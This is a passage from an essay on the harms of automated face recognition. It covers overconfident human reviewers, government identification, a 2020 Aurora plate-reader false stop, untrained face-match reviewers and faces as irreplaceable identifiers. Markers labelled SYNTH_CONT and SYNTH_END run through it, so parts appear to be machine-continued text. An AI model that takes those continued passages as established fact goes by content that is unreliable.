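Self-regard might do more harm by affecting people's decisions than by hurting their feelings. Carragher and Hancock note that people tend to ignore an automated aid when they trust themselves more. An officer who is proud of never forgetting a face may be quick to overrule a program that is usually right.

### Social role and evolutionary origin

Being overtaken at faces does more harm than being overtaken at chess, mainly because of what people use the two skills for. Governments identify people by their faces, and an identification can determine whether someone crosses a border or goes to jail, while nobody uses chess for anything comparable.

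Reading number plates helps to separate a skill's use from its origin, because reading is culturally learned. Machines can read plates on a scale that no person could, and police use them to track cars across whole cities. In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four children at gunpoint after a plate reader's alert, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from another state with the same plate number. This harm is quite similar to the harm from face recognition, although people did not evolve to read plates. People also have no natural ability to compare fingerprints or irises, but a government could use both to keep track of its population.

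Machines could also surpass people at some evolved skills and harm hardly anyone. Natural selection probably gave people some of their ability to judge ripe fruit by its colour, but a machine that sorts tomatoes better than a person mainly threatens the jobs of tomato sorters.

The evolutionary origin of face recognition may still contribute to the harm. Edakoth and colleagues point out that agencies trained people specially to review fingerprint and iris matches, because people have no natural ability to compare them. Reviewers of face matches often receive no standard training, and people assume they don't need it because everyone recognises faces in daily life. But recognising friends is a different task from matching strangers, and the mistake leaves untrained people checking programs that match faces better than they do. The harm comes from this mistaken belief about an evolved skill,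 and agencies could reduce it by testing and training their staff.

The evolution of human faces might matter more than the evolution of the skill of recognizing them. If Sheehan and Nachman are right that selection made human faces unusually easy to tell apart, it also made them unusually useful for surveillance. A chess player who dislikes engines can stop playing, but it is very hard to live an ordinary life without showing your face, partly because other people expect to see it. People also can't replace a face as they would a stolen password.
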